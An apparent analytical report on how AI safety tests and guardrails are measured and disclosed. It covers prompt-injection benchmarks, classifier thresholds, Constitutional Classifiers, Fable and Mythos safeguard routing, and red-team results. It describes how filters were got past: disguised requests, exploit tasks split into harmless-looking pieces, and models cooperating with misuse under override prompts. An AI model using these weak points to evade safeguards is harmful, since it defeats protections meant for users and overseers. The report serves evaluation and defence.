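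The tests also give attackers advantages they usually lack. Shade's attacks are tuned to the same scenarios used in the test, and it gets 200 attempts at each. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know the target's setup or task, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. The percentages are therefore poor estimates of risk in everyday use and are better suited to comparing two settings against the same attacker.

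Gray Swan, government institutes and several developers built a shared benchmark from 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks that had worked on multiple models. It allows cautious comparisons between developers. Anthropic reports that, with thinking on, a single attempt against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time, and at least one of 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the rates were 3.1% and 20.0%. If all attempts on Sol had been equally likely to succeed, the 15-attempt rate would have been 38%, so a few weak scenarios probably account for many of the successes.

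Anthropic chose to publish this ranking, in which its own model came first. It tested Claude without extra safeguards but tested the other models through their public services, which may have included some, so this difference did not favour Claude. However, the attacks were fixed in advance, and a model can improve against a fixed set without becoming equally resistant to new attacks.

For Opus 4.8, Anthropic and Gray Swan avoided that problem by holding a week-long contest in which skilled attackers developed and adapted new attacks directly against the model, without knowing which model it was. The contest tested only one setting, with high thinking effort and no safeguards.

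## Tests of guardrails at different strengths

Testing an agent with its guardrail on and off shows the guardrail's effect at one strength. Most filters can also be made stricter or looser, and the setting affects harmless users as well as attackers.

### How a threshold sets the level

Suppose a service receives 100,000 requests, 100 of them attacks. Its classifier gives each request a risk score from 0 to 1, and the service blocks requests that score above a threshold. The table gives invented results for three thresholds. For the last column, an attacker rewords a request 20 times, and the service blocks or allows each version independently.

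| Threshold | Attacks missed | Harmless requests blocked | Share of blocks that are attacks | Chance of passing the filter within 20 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 20 of 100 | 100 of 99,900 | 44% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 5 of 100 | 999 of 99,900 | 9% | 64% |
| 0.2 | 1 of 100 | 4,995 of 99,900 | 2% | 18% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 stops four more attacks and blocks about 4,000 more harmless requests. An operator might accept this trade-off to keep out requests about biological weapons, but probably not to keep out insults.

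Models that refuse nearly all dangerous prompts can differ widely in how many harmless ones they refuse. *RefusalBench*, a test of how models handle biology research prompts, found nine models that refused at least 95% of the clearly dangerous ones. Of these, Grok 4.20 refused 3% of the harmless prompts and Kimi K2.6 refused 91%. The test compared whole models rather than settings of one filter, but the same trade-off between blocking dangerous prompts and allowing harmless ones applies to filter settings.

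*RefusalBench* combines the two rates in Youden's J, the share of dangerous prompts refused minus the share of harmless ones refused. Grok 4.20 scores at least 92 points and Kimi K2.6 at most 9. J is useful for identifying a model that refuses almost everything, but not for choosing a threshold. In the invented example, J is 94 points at thresholds of both 0.5 and 0.2, although a persistent attacker succeeds far more often at 0.5.

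The Grok 4.1 model card shows that the input filter missed disguised requests far more often than direct ones, but it doesn't report how many harmless requests the filter blocked. A reader therefore can't tell whether a lower threshold would have caught the disguised requests without blocking too many harmless ones. The filter had this weakness even though xAI had trained it partly on attacks that Grok applied to the training data.

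Cloud platforms usually offer named filter levels instead of a numerical threshold, and similar names can mean almost opposite things on different platforms. In 2025, Amazon Bedrock's guardrails had four strengths for each category of harm, from "none" to "high", the strictest. Google's Gemini API named its levels after what they blocked, so "block only high" was one of the loosest. A test report that describes filtering as "high" is therefore ambiguous unless it names the platform. Google's levels depended on how likely content was to be harmful, while those on Microsoft's Azure depended on how severe the harm would be. Azure blocked content of medium severity and above by default, and customers needed Microsoft's approval to turn the filters off. Google let customers turn off its adjustable filters but kept a separate block on content that endangers children.

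### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's best-known filters are named after a "constitution", a written set of rules about which content is harmful and which is acceptable. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how the company's researchers generated training examples from these rules, so they can cover a new threat by changing the rules and retraining. The system filters both input and output. The input classifier also helps catch attempts to get around the output classifier, such as requests for an answer in a disguised form.

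Anthropic reported that the classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 automatically generated jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and the cost of running the model rose by 23.7%. Human red-teamers spent an estimated 3,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on a wide range of harmful requests, and found none. But they attacked an earlier prototype that refused too many harmless requests for general use, so the human testing and the 0.38-point rise in refusals come from filters of different strengths.

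*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Perez and Sharma, 2026) describes a successor system that reads each reply together with the conversation that led to it. The earlier classifiers examined outputs in isolation, which left them open to attacks whose pieces look harmless separately. Reading everything with a large classifier takes a lot of compute, so a classifier that needs less compute screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to one that needs more.

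If the cheap stage costs $c_1$ per exchange, the expensive stage costs $c_2$, and the cheap stage passes on a share $e$ of traffic, the average cost is

$$c_1 + e\,c_2$$

In a hypothetical example, a first stage that uses 1% as much compute as the second and passes on 1.5% of traffic would bring the average compute per exchange to 2.5% of $c_2$, a fortyfold reduction. Perez and Sharma report a reduction of that size compared with running their full classifier on every exchange.

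Running the second stage only on what the first flags saves computation but makes the system less secure. Both stages have to flag an attack to stop it, because the second never sees what the first lets through, whereas two filters that could each block on their own would stop an attack if either caught it. If the first stage catches 99% of attacks and the second catches 95% of those, the system catches about 94%. The first stage therefore needs a low threshold, which is practical because its false alarms only use some extra computation.

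The new system refused 0.05% of production traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming, no attack got answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model gives. This is strong evidence that the system resists universal jailbreaks, but an attack that got such answers to only seven of the questions would not have counted as a success.

### One model at two levels

Comparing Anthropic's Fable and Mythos, the public and restricted versions of one model, comes close to testing different guardrail levels on fixed weights. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 states that the two have identical weights. Anthropic described version 5 similarly at its launch in June 2026, and its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the current pair in similar terms.

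In Fable's cybersecurity filter, a probe screens all traffic, and a separate language model examines whatever the probe flags. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* lists what happens to requests that the classifiers block.

| Type of request | Result on Fable |
|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity, such as building exploits | Opus 4.8 answers |
| A large share of dual-use biology, such as virology and drug design | Opus 5 answers |
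| A narrow set of tasks in developing frontier language models | Opus 5 answers |
| Attempts to extract the model's reasoning | Blocked, with no substitute |

Users can turn off automatic switching, but then a blocked request pauses the conversation. They cannot turn off the classifiers, which also check files, search results and stored memory. Text that the user never typed can therefore trigger a block.

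Describing the filters as having two levels is a simplification, because Anthropic relaxes them separately for each subject. Participants in its life-sciences programme, for example, get looser biology safeguards but keep the others. In many of the system card's tests, however, "Mythos 5.1" means the model with all these added safeguards off, so the tested model has fewer safeguards than the version some approved customers receive.

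The safeguards on AI development were originally harder to see. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, quoted a passage from the Fable 5 system card describing how Anthropic would weaken the model's answers without telling the user. The methods included changing the prompt, altering the model's internal activity and fine-tuning a small set of parameters. Anthropic expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic. An outside tester would have had no sign that a guardrail was active, and fine-tuning would also have broken the assumption of identical weights. The current help page lists AI development among the tasks that trigger a visible switch to another model.

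### Moving the boundary

At launch, Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's filters to block some requests that were probably harmless but resembled dangerous ones. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) calls this a "safety margin". With the margin in place, an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary reaches only low-risk material. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 switched models in fewer than 5% of sessions at launch.

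The company soon widened the margin. On 12 June, three days after launch, the US government placed export controls on both models after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. It still trained a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged routine coding and debugging more often. Because the classifier was trained to stop that technique, a new one could succeed more often.

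Later changes made the guardrails intervene less often. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology blocked, but an August update cut biology-related switches by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). In *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic promised users of its coding tool about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity filters for Fable 5.1, released in September.

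A filter can intervene less often without becoming weaker. An operator can raise the threshold, which lets more of everything through. It can train a classifier that better separates harmful from harmless requests, which can reduce both missed attacks and false alarms. Or it can permit a subject that it used to block. Anthropic rewrote the biology rules to exempt more harmless uses and then retrained the classifier. The cybersecurity change combined a more precise classifier with a new policy that lets Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities in source code, which Fable 5 was not allowed to do. Neither announcement includes miss rates before and after on one fixed set of attacks, which would show how much protection each change removed.

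### The cost to harmless work

On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests agents on command-line tasks, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. Anthropic ran Fable with its production safeguards, and when the cybersecurity filter intervened, Opus 4.8 completed the task. In the software blog *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) interprets the 5.1-point difference as performance lost to cybersecurity safeguards on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

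That reading is plausible, but the size of the safeguards' effect is uncertain. Anthropic gives no margin of error for this benchmark. It reports a standard error of 3.5 to 4.5 points per model for a related benchmark, Terminal-Bench-Science, and if the errors here are similar, a gap of 5.1 points could easily be chance. If the safeguards did cause the whole gap, they must have changed the outcome of at least 5% of the tasks. Fable 5 had switched models in fewer than 5% of ordinary sessions, so difficult technical work would have to trigger the filters more often than ordinary use does.

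How much false alarms reduce performance also depends on what happens after a block. On OSWorld 2.0, a computer-use benchmark, a task scored zero whenever the safeguards intervened. On most other tasks, a weaker model took over and could still succeed. An operator could therefore reduce the performance lost to false alarms by choosing a better substitute model, without changing the threshold.

### How well Fable's filters resist attack

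A better substitute model also gives more help to an attacker whose request the filter has caught. With safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 produced working exploits in 245 of 250 trials against an old version of the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine. Anthropic reports no such scores for Fable 5.1, because its classifiers fired so consistently on cybersecurity tests that its results would nearly match those of Opus 4.8. When the filter catches a request, the attacker gets only the older model's abilities, and that model's own safeguards still apply. According to paddo, every successful break in Anthropic's attack evaluations of Fable 5.1 ran on the substitute model.

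Before Fable 5's launch, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak. An external partner also tried harmful single-turn requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 public jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none. But Anthropic disclosed that UK AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief initial test. The company thinks it is probably impossible to prevent all such jailbreaks, so it aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can detect them first.

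Three outside organisations attacked Fable 5.1:

| Tester | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs | About 74 hours, over 6,500 requests | No working exploit from Fable alone |
| 10a Labs | Over 6,700 prompts | No output that could be turned into a weapon |
| Gray Swan's automated attacker, in its chat test | 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions | Useful information on two dual-use questions and no harmful ones |

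Zero successes on 100 harmful questions is still compatible with a true success rate of about 3%. Trajectory Labs' testers reported 11 possible breaks, one of which Anthropic judged to be permitted work. In the other ten, the testers divided the task into requests that were each acceptable on their own, without giving Fable the overall goal. Four of those ten sessions ended with a working exploit, but only with a second, weaker model supplying critical steps.

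Anthropic argues that weaker models could probably have produced comparable results unaided, which would make the practical gain small. A stricter threshold would help little against this approach, because a filter strict enough to block the individual requests would also block a lot of ordinary programming. Anthropic keeps traffic on these models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests, though it has since begun to offer business customers alternatives.

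### An outside index of refusals

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, published a Safety Index on 1 December 2026 in *Toward a safer future*. The index combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, and gives refusals more weight. It draws on four public tests and one of the company's own, which checks whether models still refuse under common adversarial techniques. It covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns, such as child abuse and help with weapons, and leaves out subjects where the right answer is a matter of judgement.

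The company tests closed models through their developers' own services and runs open-weight models locally, without any safety classifier. A motivated attacker would face the same conditions, since someone who downloads a model can leave out the classifier. A closed model's score therefore reflects the whole system, while an open-weight model's score reflects only its training. A closed model could rise in the ranking because its developer lowered the classifier's threshold, even if the model itself hadn't changed.

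For that reason, the index counts refusals by the API separately from refusals by the model. If two systems each refuse 95% of harmful requests, but one relies on its filter for most of those refusals, bypassing the filter helps an attacker much more against that system than against the other. The separate counts can't show how the model would have responded to requests that an input filter stopped, because the model never answered them.

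Artificial Analysis developed the list of risks behind the index with Nvidia and Microsoft, and its supporters include companies that sell AI security products, such as Cisco and Gray Swan. The index is therefore independent of any one model developer but not of the industry. It compares each closed system at the filter strength its developer chose. Comparing filter strengths directly would require running the same requests through one model at several thresholds.

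### What a system prompt adds

A safety instruction in the system prompt is the weakest kind of guardrail because the model has to apply it while reading the attacker's text, whereas a classifier makes a separate decision that the model cannot override. An attacker with an API key can also leave the instruction out. Safety instructions still changed results considerably in Anthropic's coding tests of Opus 4.6 and conversation tests of Opus 5.

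Anthropic tested newer models with single harmful and harmless requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. It sent the requests through the API, both without a system prompt and with the one from its consumer site, claude.ai. The extra production filters were off in both cases.

| Model | Harmful requests assisted, no prompt | With prompt | Harmless requests refused, no prompt | With prompt |
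|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.80% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.46% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

The system prompt cut Fable 5.1's failures by a factor of about 11 and made it refuse roughly one more of every 300 harmless requests. Fable 5.1 went from worst of the four models without the prompt to nearly tied for best with it, so a comparison of models under one system prompt may not hold under another. Anthropic graded these replies strictly, and many of Fable 5.1's failures were attempts to reduce harm, such as advice on safer drug use, that contained too much practical detail.

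Anthropic judged Fable 5.1's responses appropriate throughout in 60% of simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm when the prompt was absent, and in 94% when it was present. For child safety, the share rose from 84% to 100% with the prompt. The improvement on self-harm is clear even though the result without the prompt had a margin of error of 14 points.

The wording of a safety prompt also matters, and lengthening the prompt may weaken it. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, used six known jailbreak methods on several models to compare a prompt that gave the model the role of a safe assistant with one that gave it the task of producing safe responses. Adding example exchanges raised the share of safe replies by an average of 2.0% with the role prompt but lowered it by 6.6% with the task prompt,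 and by 21.2% in the worst case.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because examples reinforce a role but draw the model's attention away from a task. To support the claim about tasks, they argue mathematically that every added token takes attention from the instruction. But the same should happen to an instruction that describes a role, so the argument alone can't explain why the effects go in opposite directions. The measured difference is therefore more useful than the explanation. They also found that models with enhanced reasoning were more vulnerable under every version of the defence, which matches most of the single-request results for Qwen3.

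### Guardrail levels in a long attack

Of these tests, the simulated conversations are the closest to a study of how guardrail level affects resistance to multi-turn pressure. The model's weights stay fixed while one guardrail layer, the prompt, varies, but there are only two levels, no prompt and the full prompt. Anthropic writes that its production filters also helped in some of these conversations but gives no rates.

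In a harder test, an automated attacker gets 400 calls to the protected model. The attacker learns when a filter has blocked it and can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. Fable 5.1 resisted about as well as Fable 5. But each model ran with its own safeguards, so the test compares complete systems and can't show how much either filter contributed. None of these studies changes a classifier's threshold in steps during the same multi-turn attack.

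Such a study would also need harmless conversations of the same length, because false alarms accumulate over a conversation just as successful attacks do. If a filter wrongly blocks 1% of harmless messages and its errors are independent, it will interrupt 18% of harmless conversations that last 20 messages. At 0.05%, it would interrupt 1%. A threshold that causes few false alarms in a single-request test can therefore be too strict for an agent that reads hundreds of documents in one job, but loosening it gives a patient attacker more chances to succeed.

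## What model documentation discloses

Conley and Chang measured a 45-point safety difference between the two modes of Grok 4.1 Fast, and wrote on Cisco's blog that they knew of no model card or public benchmark that captured a difference that large. They proposed that developers document how reasoning mode, system-prompt settings, temperature and guardrail level affect safety, alongside the capability scores they already publish.

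Conley and Chang worry that people who rely on a model often can't see these choices. A company that buys a customer-service bot, for example, may not know that the builder turned reasoning off to make replies faster. But the proposal covers more than their evidence, because they varied only the reasoning mode, and only for one model.

They also recommend that an organisation publish the ASR for each attack strategy with every release, hold back a release if the ASR for the most successful types of attack rises by more than 3 points, and review any model whose single-turn and multi-turn ASRs differ by more than 15 points. None of these practices involves settings, so a developer could follow all three while testing only its most resistant mode.

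Conley and Chang ask developers to run new tests of how a published figure changes with each setting, but their own report leaves out some of the settings behind its figures. Stating them would take only a sentence. The report gives no temperature for any of the 15 models and gives a reasoning setting only for the two versions of Grok. The omission matters for GPT-5.2 because its default reasoning effort was "none". If Conley and Chang kept that default, they measured its multi-turn ASR of 23.50% with reasoning off.

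### Results by mode in published cards

Several developers had already published safety results separately for each mode. xAI did so in its card for Grok 4.1 and OpenAI in its card for GPT-5.1, both in November 2025, six months before Cisco's report. Anthropic followed in February 2026 with its card for Opus 4.6.

The largest gap per attempt between reasoning modes in these cards and Anthropic's later ones is 33 points, for Sonnet 4.6 as a coding agent, compared with Cisco's 45. Anthropic reports a larger change for guardrails, which cut the share of browser scenarios with a successful attack on Opus 4.8 by 59 points. Cisco's claim may still hold for reasoning mode, but it is too broad to describe today's documentation if it covers every kind of setting.

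Reporting results by mode can still mislead if all the attacks are of one kind. A customer who read xAI's single-turn results might reasonably have chosen the non-thinking version of Grok 4.1, but the non-reasoning mode of the related Grok 4.1 Fast did far worse against Cisco's multi-turn attacks.

The later model card for Grok 4.20 includes the kind of result Cisco wants for system prompts. xAI ran an automated audit of how often its models cooperated with misuse when acting as agents, then repeated it with an overriding system prompt.

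| Model | Cooperated with misuse | With system prompt override |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 16% | 16% |
| Grok 4.1 | 24% | 20% |
| Grok 4.20 | 18% | 32% |

xAI explains that Grok 4.20 follows system prompts more closely, including those that encourage misuse. The card gives no sample sizes, so the small drop for Grok 4.1 could be chance. The rise for Grok 4.20 is larger, and someone who relied on the Grok 4.1 figures would not have expected it. Developers would therefore need to measure the effect of a setting again for each new model.

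### What the surveys count

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) used 100 indicators to score 13 AI developers on how much they disclose about their main models. The average score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

Some of the fall may come from changes in the index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) set stricter criteria for several indicators and scored companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and xAI for the first time. But new entrants can't explain all of the fall, because six companies that were in both editions also lost points, from 2 for Amazon to 37 for Mistral.

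Wan and colleagues found that companies tend to publish risk evaluations but often give too little detail for outsiders to reproduce them. None of the study's 100 indicator definitions mentions temperature, reasoning effort or filter thresholds. The table lists the closest indicators.

| Setting | Closest indicator | What a developer could still leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Code and prompts for reproducing the risk evaluation | The temperature, if the code doesn't set it |
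| Reasoning mode | Whether users can see the model's intermediate tokens | Whether the tests ran with reasoning on |
| System prompt | The default prompt for at least one product or channel | Whether the tests used that prompt |
| Guardrails | Protections against adversarial attacks in the developer's own products | The ASR with those protections on and off |
| Quantization | The precision served to customers in the main channels | The precision used in the tests |

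A developer that released all its evaluation code would probably reveal the temperature, so the index may include that disclosure indirectly. But it doesn't measure how many developers state the settings they used in their attack tests.

The index is also too old to show whether reporting by mode has become more common. Wan and colleagues finalised the scores before October 2025, before xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic published the cards that report results separately by mode. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists Grok 3, OpenAI's o3 and Claude 4 among the models scored.

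A developer can release a model's weights and still disclose little about the model. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all release weights, but they averaged only 30 points. Anyone with the hardware can vary the settings of their models, as researchers did with Qwen3. But a researcher whose results differ from the developer's may not be able to find out why.

The *2025 AI Agent Index*, a separate survey, covers 30 widely used AI agents. Digital Commerce 360 (2026) reported that researchers affiliated with MIT and the University of Cambridge released it in February 2026 with 45 fields of information per agent. The index found no public information for 135 of 240 safety-related fields. According to the AI Agent Index website, only four of the 13 agents with the most autonomy had published safety evaluations of their own (ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use).

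University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* lists guardrails among the safety fields. But these totals mostly show whether developers published anything. They can't show how many developers reported an attack success rate with guardrails on and off, or stated the temperature and reasoning effort.

Nearly all the indexed agents run on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. If an agent has no safety evaluation of its own, a buyer can consult the underlying model's card. But the agent's builder chooses its system prompt, its extra filters and often its reasoning effort, so the card describes the agent's resistance only if the model's developer tested a similar combination.

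### How much the documents on Grok reveal

A later model card can omit information about settings that an earlier one disclosed, as xAI's Grok cards show. The Grok 4.1 card states that both versions ran with the production system prompt, and it gives miss rates for the input filter. The Grok 4.20 card, published five months later, does not state which system prompt the jailbreak tests used. It still describes the filter as refusing almost all direct requests about restricted chemistry and biology, but gives no figures.

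These omissions make changes between releases harder to interpret. For example, successful prompt injections rose sharply between Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.20, but without the system prompt and reasoning setting for the later test, a reader can't tell how much of the rise came from the model and how much from how xAI ran it.

xAI has made at least one mistake of this kind itself. While preparing the Grok 4.1 card, it discovered that an error in the evaluation settings had limited the refusal tests in previous cards to English prompts. The test set also contained Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, Arabic and Russian. xAI corrected the error and warned that the new results weren't comparable with the old ones. An outsider could hardly have found it, because the prompts were internal.

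Cloud hosts also publish documentation, and sometimes run their own tests. In its catalogue entry for Grok 4.1 Fast Non-Reasoning, Microsoft says it found the model less safe than others it had evaluated and offered in the same way, with a higher risk of both harmful content and successful jailbreaks. Microsoft requires customers to add safety instructions and use its content filter, but warns that these will probably not remove all the risks.

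The entry for the other version, Microsoft's *Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning*, has a similar warning, but about "Grok-4.1" in general. It also describes a safety prompt that Microsoft applies to its Grok 4.1 deployment and that customers can't disable. The non-reasoning entry doesn't mention one. Customers therefore can't tell from the two entries which mode resists attacks better, or whether any difference comes from the reasoning or the prompt.

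Parts of the reasoning entry seem to describe the wrong version. The entry recommends the model for instant responses and advises switching to "the reasoning variant" for deeper analysis, although it is about that variant. If Microsoft reused text between the entries, the safety warning may not come from a test of the reasoning version.

The fixed safety prompt also complicates repeating Cisco's experiment on Azure, because it could make the model more resistant than in the original tests.

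The next table shows what five documents disclose about their adversarial tests. For Microsoft, it covers only the text of the catalogue entries, not the further benchmark results that the non-reasoning entry refers customers to.

| Document | Temperature | Reasoning | Filters | System prompt | Attempts per request | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, Grok 4.1 card, November 2025 | Not stated | On and off | Tested separately from the model | Production prompt | Not stated | Single-turn jailbreaks |
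| xAI, Grok 4.20 card, April 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | Described without figures | Not stated | Not stated | Single-turn jailbreaks |
| Microsoft, non-reasoning entry | Not stated | Off | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Microsoft, reasoning entry, May 2026 | Not stated | Unclear | Not stated | Unclear | Not stated | Not stated |
| Conley and Chang, May 2026 | Not stated | On and off for Grok | None added | None added | One per single-turn prompt | Single-turn and multi-turn, no limit given |

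None of the five Grok documents gives a temperature, three make clear whether the model was reasoning, and one gives the number of attempts. They are only an illustration from one model family, and other developers may disclose more. Anthropic's recent cards, for example, give the number of attempts for their prompt-injection tests and separate the results by whether thinking and safeguards were on.

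Publishing sampling settings takes little space. Vals AI's *Grok 4.1 Fast (Reasoning)*, a page of capability results, lists a temperature of 0.7, a top-p of 0.95, the default top-k and a limit of two million output tokens. A safety test could report the same four settings.

### One name, several guardrail levels

Complete documentation of a model's own settings may not tell a customer which system will answer a request. Several outside organisations reported that they couldn't fully evaluate Claude Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8, according to *Testing Mythos and Fable, Moving Beyond SWE-bench, Nvidia's Open Contender*, an issue of a DeepLearning.AI newsletter. On one benchmark, ProgramBench, Fable passed 100% of the prompts to Opus 4.8, so a score published under Fable's name would have measured the older model.

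A developer can also test one guardrail level and apply the result to another. In the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic describes how well Mythos 5 resists attacks on agents and applies the conclusion to Fable 5 "by extension". This is reasonable when the model they share handles the request, but Fable can pass a blocked request to Opus 4.8, which was much more vulnerable than Mythos 5 in Anthropic's coding tests. The Mythos result may therefore overstate how well an agent running on Fable resists attack.

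OpenAI varies its protections by account. Its safety overview says GPT-6 Astra was trained so that OpenAI can adjust the model for users flagged as potentially high risk. In another post about the model, OpenAI says it is stricter with accounts it considers higher risk.

This is a sensible defence, but it makes outside testing harder. A researcher who sends thousands of jailbreaks could look like an attacker and so measure a stricter system than ordinary users face. OpenAI reports in the same post that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. To apply that figure to their own product, customers need to know which level of protection it describes.

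### What rules and guidance ask for

Conley and Chang also looked at government guidance. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls for adversarial testing in its AI Risk Management Framework and the accompanying generative AI profile. In the EU, Article 15 of the AI Act requires robustness and cybersecurity testing for high-risk systems. Conley and Chang expect these provisions to take effect in December 2027.

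As Conley and Chang read them, neither framework specifies whether tests should use one turn or many, or requires results for each attack strategy. If that is right, a developer could meet a general requirement for adversarial testing by sending single-turn prompts to its model's most resistant mode. They don't discuss whether either framework calls for reporting the temperature, reasoning mode or guardrail level. Cisco would also benefit commercially from more detailed requirements.

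Article 15 applies to high-risk uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants, so it may affect the company that builds such a product more directly than the developer of the underlying model. That company would need the model developer's results for the mode it plans to use, or need to run its own tests.

The EU also has a voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose models. Wan and colleagues found that companies that signed it scored slightly higher for transparency than those that didn't. Most of the difference came from information about how people may use the models, such as usage policies, rather than from evaluations. The comparison covers only 13 companies, and those that signed may already have been more open.

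Conley and Chang say companies' own safety policies leave a similar gap. They welcome the public risk reports that Anthropic introduced under its Responsible Scaling Policy, but note that these focus on whether a model has reached catastrophic levels of capability. A model can be well below those levels and still become much easier to manipulate when a customer changes a setting.

Buyers could ask for this information without waiting for new rules. Conley and Chang suggest that buyers require sellers to disclose both single-turn and multi-turn ASRs, or commission independent tests before approving a model. A contract could also name the settings the buyer intends to use. Large buyers have more power to insist on this than small ones, who would still depend on whatever the developer publishes.

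### The case against fuller disclosure

Disclosure would help legitimate customers more than attackers, because customers are less likely to test the modes themselves. Attackers could use a table showing that attacks succeed twice as often with reasoning off to choose a mode, but they could learn the same thing from a small test. At the rates Cisco measured for Grok 4.1 Fast, someone who tried ten multi-turn attacks in each mode could expect about nine successes with reasoning off and four with it on.

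The objection is stronger for filters, because a developer that published its exact thresholds, or examples of attacks that got through, could save an attacker a lot of work. It can publish less sensitive information instead, such as the miss rates in xAI's Grok 4.1 card. Those rates show customers that disguised requests get past the filter more often, without giving anyone a working attack.

A second difficulty is the number of combinations to test. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 together offer five effort levels and two levels of safeguards. Testing each combination with and without a system prompt would take 20 rounds. With 2,006 single-turn prompts per round, as in Cisco's study, that comes to 40,120 prompts, more than Cisco sent to all of the 15 models it tested.

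A developer could instead test the default configuration and then change one setting at a time, which would take seven rounds. This approach can miss interactions between settings. In Anthropic's coding tests of Opus 4.8, attacks succeeded on 2.09% of attempts with both thinking and safeguards on. Turning off only thinking raised the rate by 2.02 percentage points, and turning off only safeguards raised it by 4.94. Adding both increases predicts a rate of 9.05% with both off, but the measured rate was 17.44%. An eighth round, on the weakest combination that a customer can select, would catch much of this interaction and bring the total to 16,048 prompts.

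Results also go out of date quickly. xAI had already retired Grok 4.1 Fast from its own service when Cisco published its report. Developers can partly address this by tying each figure to a model version and updating their documents. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a dated change log, with clarifications about the alignment tests added six days after publication. System cards describe a model only at release, so OpenAI also created an evaluations hub to share safety results after launch. An old result still has some value if customers still use that version through another host.

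Commercial incentives may be a bigger obstacle than any of these. Wan and colleagues suggest that major developers want to avoid very low transparency scores but have little reason to aim for very high ones. A developer that publishes results for its weakest configuration can look worse than a competitor that publishes results only for its strongest.

Summaries by other people add to that problem. The headline figures in a blog post by Digital Applied (2026) are a coding ASR of 0.41% for Anthropic's newer model and 2.09% for Opus 4.8. They include the number of attempts per scenario but don't mention that safeguards were on. Without safeguards, the rate for Opus 4.8 was at least three times as high. If every developer had to report results for the same configuration first, such as the default settings without optional safeguards, a summary that quoted only one number per model would at least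 compare models under the same conditions.
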